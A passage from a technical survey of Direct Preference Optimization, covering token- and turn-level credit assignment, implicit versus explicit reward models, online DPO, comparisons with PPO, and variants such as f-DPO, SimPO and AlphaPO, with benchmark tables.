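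Two responses pass through different states once they diverge, and with unequal weights the terms for those states no longer cancel as they do in DPO's derivation. Zhu and colleagues drop the leftover term, arguing that it doesn't depend on the policy and so can't change which policies make the preferred response more likely to win. This is true for a single label, but when labels conflict, the term affects the margin at which they balance. Suppose annotators prefer one response 73% of the time, which means log-odds of 1, and the leftover term already equals 1. The policy's weighted margin should then stay at zero, but training without the term raises it to 1. If the argument held for whole datasets, DPO could also ignore Z(x) when comparing answers to different prompts.

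Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, acknowledge that the terms don't cancel and call their loss an approximation. They also update the weights during training, because the tokens with the largest log-ratios keep changing. In one run, only about a third of the tokens in the top 20% by weight early on were still there at the end. A small network sets each token's weight from the current size of its log-ratio and the reference policy's uncertainty at that point. It takes uncertainty into account because log-ratios are noisier where many tokens are plausible. The weights average 1 within each response, and the network learns them by reducing the preference loss.

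Both papers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts. The model generated five responses to each prompt, and the reward model ArmoRM selected the best and worst as a pair. The table gives raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and a score out of ten on MT-Bench, where an AI judge grades answers to multi-turn questions.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
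| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| TDPO | 41.3% | 36.7% | 8.0 |
| Se-DPO with frozen weights | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

TDPO adds a separate KL penalty at each token but uses no token rewards, and it did about as well as DPO. Working at the token level therefore isn't enough by itself to improve on DPO.

It is less clear that the other gains come from better credit assignment. TGDPO uses no new human labels, but its second run starts with information from a finished model. Zhu and colleagues took the token weights from a poor DPO model and a good one, with AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%, and the second runs reached 42.8% and 43.9%. They present this as robustness, but it could also mean that the accuracy of the weights hardly matters.

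A different experiment suggests that the source of the weights does matter. Starting from a model without earlier preference training, TGDPO scored 12.8% with weights from DPO and 26.9% with weights from SimPO, a variant that averages log-probabilities over a response's length. DPO alone scored 9.9% and SimPO alone 16.4%. TGDPO may therefore work partly by passing on what another model has learned. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each response would test credit assignment more directly.

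Se-DPO's larger gains are also hard to interpret. Its answers on AlpacaEval 2 were about a fifth longer than DPO's, although it still led by 47.4% to 38.2% after an adjustment for length. The figures for DPO and TGDPO are identical to those in Zhu and colleagues' paper, which suggests that Zhao, Wang and Wu copied them instead of running those methods again. Small differences in set-up could then account for some of the gap. For the two smaller models, Zhao, Wang and Wu trained adapters with Se-DPO and compared them with Zhu and colleagues' results.

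The fall on MT-Bench is also hard to explain by credit assignment. When the experiment used a different reward model, Se-DPO averaged 7.4, against 8.0 for DPO. Se-DPO scored above 9 in writing, role-play, science and the humanities, but only 4.5 in reasoning, 4.6 in coding and 3.9 in mathematics. We would expect better credit for individual steps to help most in those last three subjects. There is no matching breakdown for DPO, so we can't tell how much each subject contributed to the fall.

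### Labelling every prefix

Mathematics is a better test of credit assignment because a solution can have an identifiable wrong step. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO-style reward models are bad at finding such steps because training uses the sum of the log-ratios, while users interpret the individual log-ratios. Their alternative, the Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM), trains on every prefix of a solution to make the average log-ratio up to each token high if the final answer is correct and low if it is wrong.

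Each label records only whether this attempt succeeded from that point, so even correct steps in a failed solution are labelled as failures. But over many attempts, the scores of prefixes that usually lead to success will rise. If a policy writes the two-token responses at random and only AC counts as correct, responses starting with A succeed half the time and those starting with B never do. Labels on the prefixes therefore separate A from B directly, without any judgement of individual steps. The scores depend on which policy finishes the solutions, so developers have to refresh them as the policy changes.

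To collect data, Gao and colleagues sampled five solutions to each problem and checked the final answers automatically. When a problem had both correct and incorrect solutions, they kept one of each. They tested the reward models on ProcessBench, which measures how well a model locates errors in mathematical reasoning. They also used the models' scores as token-level credit in reinforcement learning, alongside the check on the final answer, and measured the policy's average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

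| Model | Finding errors: DPO | Finding errors: IPVRM | Accuracy: answer check only | Accuracy: with DPO credit | Accuracy: with IPVRM credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.8 | 39.1 | 14.5% | 14.0% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 45.6 | 33.5% | 34.3% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.5 | 34.0 | 4.2% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.9 | 38.3 | 9.8% | 8.8% | 9.9% |

The scores for finding errors are F1 scores, which balance missed errors against false alarms. IPVRM did better with every model, but by much less with the 8-billion-parameter one. DPO's credit improved the final policy in two cases and made it worse in the other two, so it did not reliably help training.

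The two reward models were much closer at choosing the best of several complete solutions. With Qwen3-8B, DPO chose correctly 46.7% of the time and IPVRM 46.8%. One would expect this if training on whole-response labels gives a useful total reward but leaves the rewards of the parts poorly determined. However, the complete solutions came from the same policy as the training data, while those in ProcessBench had an unfamiliar layout, which may explain some of DPO's difficulty there.

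IPVRM also learns only from final answers, so its advantage doesn't come from step labels. It applies each outcome to every prefix, which gives it more training signal per outcome. Gao and colleagues found that weighting early prefixes more heavily improved error detection, while weighting late ones more heavily improved the choice between complete solutions. Both results fit their explanation, but IPVRM also averages over length and adds a fixed margin, which could contribute to the gain. IPVRM is a reward model for reinforcement learning and doesn't replace DPO as a way of training a policy.

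### When users and tools also act

The token-level derivation requires both responses to start from the same state. Comparing single turns from two different conversations, or single actions from different points in a task, can break this condition. In the two-token example, suppose an annotator compares C after A with C after B, and all the reward comes at the end. The rewards are 2 and 0, so C after A wins 88% of the time. DPO would push the gap between the log-ratios towards 2, but the correct gap is 0.57, because the two starting states differ in value by 1.43. Training could produce a gap of 2 by lowering the probability of C after B to 12%, although C and D are equally good there.

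The derivation also needs each action to have a predictable result. Adding a token to a text always does. A calculator causes no trouble either, because the same input always gives the same output. But a user's reply or the result of a live web search can vary, and then the value of the next state may be higher or lower than expected. The formula for the total gains another term:

total reward = V*(s₀) + Σ β log(π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + Σ (V*(s′) − expected V*(s′)).

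The last sum measures luck, which usually differs between two attempts at the same task. So the sum doesn't cancel, and DPO attributes its effect to the policy's decisions.

Suppose an agent can search an archive or answer from memory. The search finds a crucial document one time in five, for a reward of 10, and otherwise earns 0. Answering from memory always earns 1. Searching is better by 1 on average, but if labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards, it wins only 42% of comparisons. DPO therefore learns a reward gap of 0.34 in favour of answering from memory. Luck has the same effect here as the hidden differences between annotators in the college-admissions example. An explicit reward model that is given the search result could learn all three rewards correctly, and reinforcement learning would then average over the search outcomes.

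Treating the search result as part of the response doesn't solve the problem, because the policy could then fit the labels by assigning more probability to lucky results, even though it can't produce them.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that DPO on complete trajectories (records of everything an agent did and saw) could teach web-browsing agents how best to explore. Their theorem supports this only when the outcome of each action is predictable. Otherwise, the agent may learn to avoid exploration that usually fails but occasionally succeeds.

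### Do people judge results or decisions?

All this assumes that annotators judge a trajectory by the sum of its rewards. In the regret model of preferences, which Rafailov and colleagues credit to Knox and colleagues, people instead judge how far each decision fell short of the best one available. An agent that searched the archive and found nothing still made the right decision, so an annotator who judges by regret wouldn't mark it down.

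Under this account, the difference between two trajectories is the difference between their summed advantages. The optimal policy's log-ratios are those advantages, so a loss like DPO's works without having to cancel starting values or luck. In the archive example, annotators would prefer searching 73% of the time whether or not the document was found, and the policy would learn the correct gap of 1. Contrastive Preference Learning, by Hejna and colleagues, uses the regret model to train policies directly from preferences. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the method applies to decision processes in general, not only to token generation.

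When two responses have the same prompt and nothing random happens, the total reward equals the summed advantages plus a shared constant. The total-reward and regret models then predict the same choices, so ordinary comparisons of chatbot answers can't show which one people follow. The difference matters for agents, where an automatic test of whether a task succeeded measures the result, so the regret model wouldn't describe its labels. A person could judge the agent's decisions instead, but only by knowing what other options it had and how well they usually work.

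### Turn-level training for agents

Most agent versions of DPO compare results. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three. ETO pairs an expert's trajectory with a failed attempt by the agent and applies DPO to the whole trajectories. DMPO adds length normalisation, because failed attempts can run for many extra steps. SDPO uses a GPT model to select segments with the same number of turns. But if a segment stops partway through a conversation, the value of its last state also enters the total. This value cancels only if both segments end in equally valuable states, which having the same number of turns doesn't guarantee.

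Zhao and colleagues give more weight to turns where the fine-tuned agent had low confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote, so the weights need no extra labels. In one failed attempt, confidence fell sharply at the tenth and eleventh turns, where they say the agent went wrong. They combine these weights with a different loss, density ratio estimation, which trains the policy to imitate the preferred trajectories.

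They tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and on ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's average rewards, on a scale of 0 to 100, for task types from the training data and for new variations.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70.7 | 83.6 | 71.8 | 61.8 |
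| ETO | 75.0 | 86.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| DPO with turn weights | 74.8 | 87.3 | 72.3 | 63.4 |
| New loss without turn weights | 75.0 | 89.3 | 72.3 | 63.9 |
| New loss with turn weights | 75.5 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 64.5 |

Adding the turn weights to the new loss improved results by only 0.4 to 0.8 points. On every test, this improvement was smaller than the spread reported for the unweighted version across five random seeds, which was 0.8 to 1.4 points. Adding the weights to DPO improved results by 3.2 points on the familiar ScienceWorld tasks, but elsewhere the change was between −0.2 and 0.7 points. Most of the improvement on new ALFWorld tasks came from the change of loss.

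Low confidence is also only a rough sign of which turn is at fault. An agent can be confident about a bad decision, or unsure only about how to word a good one. Zhao and colleagues also leave randomness in the environment out of their derivation, so when a user's reply decides whether the task succeeds, training with turn weights would still reward or punish the agent for luck.

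## Does DPO do as well as a separate reward model and reinforcement learning?

DPO usually does not do quite as well. In most published comparisons, training on fresh responses scored by a separate reward model beats DPO on a fixed dataset, by under one point to more than ten. The range is wide partly because the studies measure different things. Some test whether DPO's implicit reward scores unfamiliar answers as accurately as an explicit reward model does. Others keep DPO and change only where the responses come from, or compare models trained with DPO and with reinforcement learning.

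### Judging unfamiliar answers

An explicit reward model and DPO's implicit reward can start from the same language model, train on the same pairs and minimise the same loss. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both on three datasets of chatbot answers, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how often each gave the preferred response the higher score. On held-out pairs from the training dataset the two did about equally well, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of runs. On other datasets the explicit model was ahead in over 90% of runs, but the gap was small, with the implicit reward's accuracy 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

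Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause. They trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them under two kinds of change. The first changed the wording but kept the meaning; for the chat data, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The second changed the subject, for example from chat to maths and code. The table shows how often each reward ranked a pair of responses correctly.

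| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Same answers, new wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat (UltraFeedback) | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

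The implicit reward did worst, compared with the explicit reward model, when the subject stayed the same and only the wording changed. After training on one set of maths solutions, it was little better than chance on another set that the explicit model ranked almost perfectly. But it scored 10 points higher than the explicit model when models trained on chat were tested on maths and code, so implicit rewards don't always generalise worse. Lin and colleagues' unfamiliar datasets were mostly chat and summaries, which may be closer to a change of wording than to a change of subject. That doesn't explain why they found no gap on familiar data while the later study found a 10-point gap on UltraFeedback.

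The difference comes from how each reward scores a response. An explicit reward model turns the whole response into a hidden embedding and scores that. Paraphrases tend to have similar embeddings, so raising the score of one raises the others too. The implicit reward is calculated from the probabilities of the particular tokens in the response, and raising the probability of one token takes probability away from the alternatives.

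Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes", "Sure", "No" or "Nope", each 25% of the time, and the training data prefer "Yes" to "No". Suppose also that training changes only the token vectors and the hidden embeddings stay fixed. DPO then raises the score of "Yes", lowers that of "No", and leaves the other two unchanged. Once those two scores have each moved by 1, the model answers "Yes" 53% of the time, "No" 7%, and "Sure" and "Nope" 20% each. "Sure" has lost implicit reward although it means the same as "Yes", and it is still tied with "Nope".

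Razin and colleagues proved that this happens generally for one-token responses when the embeddings are fixed. However good the embeddings are, the implicit reward's accuracy on tokens missing from the training data stays at 50%, while an explicit model can rank such tokens correctly if the embeddings separate good answers from bad ones. (The earlier example of likelihood displacement did the reverse, moving the hidden embedding and fixing the token vectors. Real training changes both.)

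With longer responses, the implicit reward can do worse than guessing. The researchers wrote four sentences that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained four small models to prefer agreement, this time changing all the weights. Both kinds of reward ranked the original sentences perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward models scored 100% and the implicit ones about 2%, so the implicit ones almost always ranked them backwards. According to the analysis, making one token more likely lowers the probability of its plausible substitutes the most, and a paraphrase often uses those substitutes. This is an extreme test because there were only eight training sentences, while a varied dataset would contain many wordings of the same idea.

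### Is generating an answer harder than judging it?

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has a harder job than a reward model, which suggests a rival explanation. If good answers are harder to write than to recognise, DPO's implicit reward should be harder to learn than a separate reward model, because it comes from the policy that has to write the answers.

Razin and colleagues showed that this doesn't follow, because the implicit reward measures change from the reference policy. A policy's implicit reward can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). For a margin of 1 at β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a trillion attempts, the trained policy could rank all answers perfectly and still solve it only once in 45 million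 attempts.

They tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time and the explicit reward 98.0%. Yet the policy that defines the implicit reward produced no valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

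*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, argues instead that DPO generalises worse because it learns to generate rather than to discriminate, and that its objective needs a larger model to fit well. The Hamiltonian result is a clear counterexample to the strong version of the first claim, that a policy must learn to write good answers before it can judge them. It is weaker evidence against the second claim because, although a billion-parameter model fitted that training set perfectly, human preferences are noisier and more varied than routes through a network.

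The workshop paper also blames DPO's reliance on the probabilities of individual tokens from a large vocabulary, which is similar to Razin and colleagues' explanation. It proposes using the raw token scores as the reward, without converting them into probabilities. In the four-word example, this would stop the reward of "Sure" from falling, but "Sure" and "Nope" would still tie. The change would also break the link between reward and policy that DPO's derivation depends on. It therefore makes most sense for methods that use an implicit reward only to judge responses, and the paper recommends it for one of these, PRIME.

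### Fresh responses or a fixed dataset

Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with new pairs of responses that the current policy generates and a person or a reward model labels. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that DPO did better when trained on the model's own responses than on responses from elsewhere. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, likewise found that DPO improved when they reduced the mismatch between the dataset and the policy's own responses.

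The gain from further rounds of DPO depends on the reward used to choose the preferred responses. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using new prompts but no new human labels. Ordinary DPO had already raised the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. The further rounds raised it to 11.1% with DPO's own implicit reward and to 13.9% with an explicit reward model trained on the original data.

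Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a more tightly controlled version of this experiment. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO as the optimiser throughout, so that differences between PPO and DPO could not affect the result. They also tuned ordinary DPO at length, and it scored well above the results in earlier papers. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy and learned from the same human comparisons. For each prompt, they sampled 25 summaries from the policy and used the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest as the new preference pair.

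This version of online DPO beat ordinary DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points in win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap hardly changed with less human data. Extra training doesn't explain the gap, because online DPO took the same number of steps from the same starting point, and a round of online DPO after ordinary DPO did better than a second pass through the original data.

### How a reward model can help without new information

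This is a strange result, because all the human judgements were already in the comparisons that DPO used. The reward model can only lose some of that information, and sampling from the policy adds none. Like Shi and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes have the same optimum if both networks can express the same rewards and training is exact. (The proof with a reference policy also requires the best policy to be one that the network can reach. Gopalan and colleagues showed what can go wrong for DPO otherwise.)

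Their explanation is that a good judge is often simpler than a good policy. In their maze example, a judge only has to recognise a valid route, which it can learn from routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to choose the right turn at every junction, so it needs examples that cover all of them. DPO must find such a policy directly from the labels. The two-stage method first finds a simple reward that fits the labels, then considers only policies that are best for a reward of that kind, which is a much smaller set.

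The number of weights again gives no reason to expect this, because the reward model and the policy have almost the same architecture. The explanation therefore also assumes that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when they are large enough to represent complicated ones. Many researchers believe this, for several reasons, but it remains an assumption here. Under that assumption, DPO could in principle catch up if it were restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to do this except to train the reward model and then optimise for it.

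They also tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, whereas more samples should have helped further if they merely made the optimisation easier. They then built a narrow dataset from the starting model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o, and online DPO still improved a policy that had already been through ordinary DPO. If the advantage came from reward models being better at learning from varied data, it should have vanished on this dataset.

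However, online DPO from the starting model only matched ordinary DPO on that narrow dataset. If passing the labels through a simple judge were enough to beat ordinary DPO, we might have expected online DPO to win here too. Part of the gap in the main experiment may therefore have arisen because people compared summaries written by other models. DPO's original recipe avoids this by sampling from the model it is about to train.

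The better evidence for their explanation comes from experiments in which judging is about as hard as writing. When the task was to write a two-word summary, online DPO improved on ordinary DPO by about one point at most. It brought no improvement when the reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. Judging is no easier than writing in that case, because computing ROUGE-L requires the reference summary, and a model that has the reference can copy it.

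Razin and colleagues' account would also predict the second of these results, because ROUGE-L counts matching words and so doesn't disadvantage a judge that relies on surface tokens. The two-word result is harder to explain with their theory, in which implicit rewards fail even on single-token responses. But two words may also leave little room for any method to improve, and the true cause could be a mixture of both. Razin and colleagues accept that a gap between generating and judging could make DPO's policies worse, but deny that it explains the lower accuracy of DPO's implicit reward.

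Swamy and colleagues found that explicit reward models fitted held-out comparisons best, followed by implicit rewards without a reference policy, and then DPO's usual implicit reward, which includes one. When each reward was used to pick the best of N summaries, the same order emerged as N grew. Dividing by the reference policy's probabilities therefore seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, but most of the gap must have another cause, since Razin and colleagues also found that removing the reference didn't close it.

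### DPO against PPO on the same data

None of this shows that reinforcement learning is better than DPO, because online DPO uses a reward model and fresh responses without PPO. Direct comparisons of PPO and DPO change both the data and the optimiser, so they don't isolate the optimiser's effect.

Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that PPO had lost earlier comparisons because people ran it badly. They found that it needed large batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. With these in place, they report, PPO beat DPO in every experiment, from dialogue to programming contests. (Their abstract also claims state-of-the-art results on those contests. The figures behind that claim, 22.4% against 16.4%, compare their 34-billion-parameter PPO model with the older AlphaCode system, not with DPO.)

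They traced DPO's weakness to its loss, which doesn't constrain the probability of responses that nobody has judged. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one such response from 11% to 23%, while PPO's KL penalty kept it low.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a smaller difference. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 with each method on five preference datasets, using the same comparisons for DPO as for PPO's reward model, and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. The table shows the overall average and two of the six category scores that make it up.

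| Preference data | Average: DPO | Average: PPO | Coding: DPO | Coding: PPO | Truthfulness: DPO | Truthfulness: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.8 | 56.8 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 42.4 | 46.4 | 56.2 | 54.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | 45.9 | 46.4 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
| Anthropic's conversations | 57.8 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 60.0 | 58.0 |
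| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 68.1 | 60.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 69.3 | 71.5 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on every dataset, but its overall lead was only 0.7 points. Its clearest advantage was in coding, where DPO sometimes made the model worse and PPO never did. PPO's models were less truthful than DPO's on four of the five datasets. Some of the other differences depend heavily on one dataset. For example, PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where DPO made the model much less safe.

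The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. Across 14 datasets, the average score after DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Ivison and colleagues also found that a better reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Training the reward model on a wider mixture of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. A larger, 70-billion-parameter reward model raised the policy's accuracy on school maths problems from 53% to 58% and hardly changed anything else. So the accuracy gaps between implicit and explicit rewards needn't produce equally large gaps between the final models.

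The 0.7-point lead that Ivison and colleagues found isn't comparable with the 10 to 12 points that Swamy and colleagues found. Swamy and colleagues measured win rates on the task that the models had trained for, while Ivison and colleagues averaged over many skills, including factual knowledge, which preference training hardly affected whatever the method. On AlpacaEval 2, which also uses win rates, PPO led by 3.4 points on average. Ivison and colleagues' PPO models were also much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may account for some of PPO's gain in maths.

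### When optimisation is the bottleneck

*Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) weakens the case for reinforcement learning, although it favours RLHF in theory. Its theoretical objection to DPO is that the loss and the win rate can fall together, even if DPO always trains on fresh responses. This is because a policy can become better at predicting which of two answers people prefer without writing the preferred one more often.

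In their experiments, though, RLHF fell well short of the win rates its optimum should reach. They trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, using a judge model to relabel the data and measure the results. They then replaced PPO's learned reward with the judge itself, to remove errors in the reward as a possible cause. The results generally got worse. On the OpenAssistant dataset, the win rate over the starting model was between 58% and 67% with the learned reward, depending on β, and between 44% and 54% with the judge.

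That comparison is imperfect because the judge scored each response against one random response from the starting model, which adds noise, whereas the learned reward scored each response alone. Still, across all the versions Zhang and Ranganath tried, how far training had reduced its own loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of objective, β or source of preferences did. They conclude that RLHF has the best objective but is the hardest to optimise, with supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers at the other extreme and DPO in between.

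This helps to reconcile the results on Reddit summaries, where DPO beat PPO in 2023 and online DPO beat ordinary DPO in 2025. Both results make sense if the reward model and fresh responses helped all along, but PPO, as people then ran it, lost the benefit. However, the Pythia models in both 2025 studies are small and old, and large developers have much more experience of making reinforcement learning work.

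### DPO in current training pipelines

Outside such experiments, developers rarely choose between DPO and a reward model. Razin and colleagues note that developers use explicit reward models to label pairs for DPO and similar methods, to filter data, and to provide rewards for reinforcement learning. In the multi-round pipelines that Lambert describes, DPO can be the low-compute step that trains a policy on a reward model's labels.

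By early 2025, developers of the most capable models had moved towards on-policy training. Swamy and colleagues observed that these developers almost always trained a reward model first and then used it to score new responses, and that OpenAI and DeepSeek trained their reasoning models o1 and R1 with on-policy reinforcement learning. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, similarly remarks that DPO "remains underutilized in state-of-the-art LLMs". Neither paper surveyed developers, and both remarks are now more than a year old.

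Reasoning models changed the comparison because a program can often check the answer to a maths problem or run a piece of code. Reinforcement learning on those tasks needs no learned reward, so it no longer matters whether an implicit or an explicit reward generalises better to new wording. DPO can use the same checks by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones, but the pairs become outdated as the policy improves unless developers keep sampling new ones. Most open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a summary, have no such check, so training still has to rely on people's preferences or a model of them.

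## How much of DPO can be changed while its derivation still holds?

DPO's derivation still holds with many other penalties, losses and models of how annotators choose. It needs an unknown constant to cancel when annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and the constant still cancels with these changes. However, all these versions still give each response a single score. In the most careful comparison so far, no alternative clearly beat DPO once the researchers had tuned every method.

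A developer can replace three parts of DPO separately:

- The penalty for moving away from the reference policy sets the shape of the implicit reward. DPO uses KL divergence, which makes the reward a logarithm.
- The link function turns a difference in rewards into a probability of choosing one response. DPO uses the sigmoid.
- The final loss measures how well those probabilities fit the labels. DPO uses minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed choice.

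### Changing the penalty

Write z for the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). KL belongs to a family of penalties called f-divergences, which Raheja and Pochhi define as the average of f(z) over responses from the reference policy, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For KL, f(z) = z log z. If the penalty is β times such an average, the best policy satisfies

r(x,y) = β f′(z) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

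where f′ is the slope of f. The last term cancels in comparisons as before, so β f′(z) can take the place of β log z in the DPO loss. This generalisation is f-DPO, which Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, credit to Wang and colleagues.

The table compares three penalties. Adding a constant to a reward shape makes no difference, so each shape is shifted to equal zero at z = 1.

| Penalty | Reward shape | z = 0.1 | z = 1 | z = 10 |
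|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π_ref), as in DPO | log z | −2.3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π) | 1 − 1/z | −9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| KL plus χ², as in χPO | z + log z − 1 | −3.2 | 0 | 11.3 |

The entries are rewards in units of β, relative to a response whose probability stays the same. With DPO's penalty, a response becomes ten times as likely if its reward is 2.3β higher, and a tenth as likely if its reward is 2.3β lower. With forward KL, a reward only 0.9β higher is enough for a tenfold increase, but the reward must be 9β lower for a tenfold decrease, so the policy still produces nearly everything that the reference policy produced. With χPO's combined penalty, large increases in probability instead require a much higher reward.

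The formula for the reward fails if the best policy gives a response a probability of exactly zero, because any lower reward would then lead to the same policy. To rule this out, f′(z) must fall without limit as z approaches zero. All three shapes in the table meet this condition, but the χ² penalty used by itself does not, because its f′(z) is z − 1, which never goes below −1.

Many shapes belong to the family (1 − z^(−α))/α. The shape approaches log z as α approaches 0, and it is 1 − 1/z at α = 1 and z − 1 at α = −1. According to Gupta and colleagues, f-DPO keeps α between 0 and 1 so that the constant cancels. They also report that no value of α generalised better than ordinary DPO in the f-DPO experiments.

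The length of responses may explain that result. The ratio z compares the probabilities of whole responses, and at β = 0.1 a reward difference of 2 corresponds to log-ratios that differ by 20. Forward KL gives a response with a log-ratio of 10 a reward of almost exactly 1, in units of β, and a response with a log-ratio of −10 a reward of about −22,000. A third response with a log-ratio of 5 would get 0.993. The loss therefore barely distinguishes between responses that have become more likely, while those that have become less likely get enormous negative rewards.

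### SimPO and AlphaPO

SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), by Meng and colleagues, removes the reference policy. Its implicit reward is the average log-probability of a response's tokens,

(β/|y|) log π(y|x),

where |y| is the number of tokens. The loss for one comparison is

−log σ(reward of y_w − reward of y_l − γ),

where γ is a fixed target margin.

If each token has a probability of one half, a response of 100 tokens has a total log-probability of −69 and one of 200 tokens has −139. DPO corrects for this effect of length by comparing the policy with the reference policy, which also gives long responses low probabilities. SimPO has no reference policy, so it uses the average log-probability per token, which is −0.69 for both responses.

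Gupta and colleagues explain γ by comparing it with the reference term in DPO's margin. DPO subtracts β log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)), which differs from pair to pair, while SimPO always subtracts γ. This amounts to assuming that the reference policy favours the preferred response by the same amount in every pair. It protects SimPO from a bad reference policy and saves the memory that a second model would need.

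But SimPO also gives up the equivalence with RLHF. It scores a response using the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and these means don't have to sum to one across responses. Suppose a policy writes two tokens and picks each at random from two equally likely options. Each of the four possible responses has a probability of 1/4 but a geometric mean of 1/2, so the four means add up to 2. DPO's derivation uses probabilities that sum to one, so we can't use it to work out which objective SimPO's best policy would maximise.

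AlphaPO adds the family of shapes from the previous section to SimPO. If p̄ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, its reward is

β(1 − p̄^(−α))/α.

The limit α = 0 gives SimPO. AlphaPO doesn't derive this reward from a penalty, so α can also be negative.

To see what α does, Gupta and colleagues calculated how strongly one pair of responses would affect one of the model's weights. The responses have average log-probabilities of −1 and −2, with β = 1 and γ = 0. The table shows the size of the gradient.

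| α | Preferred response is the more likely one | Preferred response is the less likely one |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 0 (SimPO) | 1.26 | 3.41 |
| 0.25 | 1.63 | 7.05 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 0.00000002 | 383 |

A large positive α concentrates training almost entirely on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order, and a large negative α makes every update small. Both should limit likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred response's probability during training. Gupta and colleagues found in their training runs that likelihoods shifted least when α was far from zero in either direction, but win rates were highest when α was slightly positive. They argue that a controlled amount of displacement helps by making responses more varied.

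In the main experiments, each model generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts, and a reward model (PairRM or ArmoRM) picked the best and worst response to each prompt as a preference pair. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | Reward model | DPO | SimPO | AlphaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | PairRM | 39.2% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ArmoRM | 47.2% | 51.7% | 53.0% |
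| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | ArmoRM | 67.8% | 73.7% | 74.1% |

AlphaPO's largest gain over DPO was with Mistral-7B, where it reached 33.0% compared with DPO's 22.0%. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't adjust for length, AlphaPO led DPO by only half a point in both Llama experiments and trailed it by three points with Gemma.

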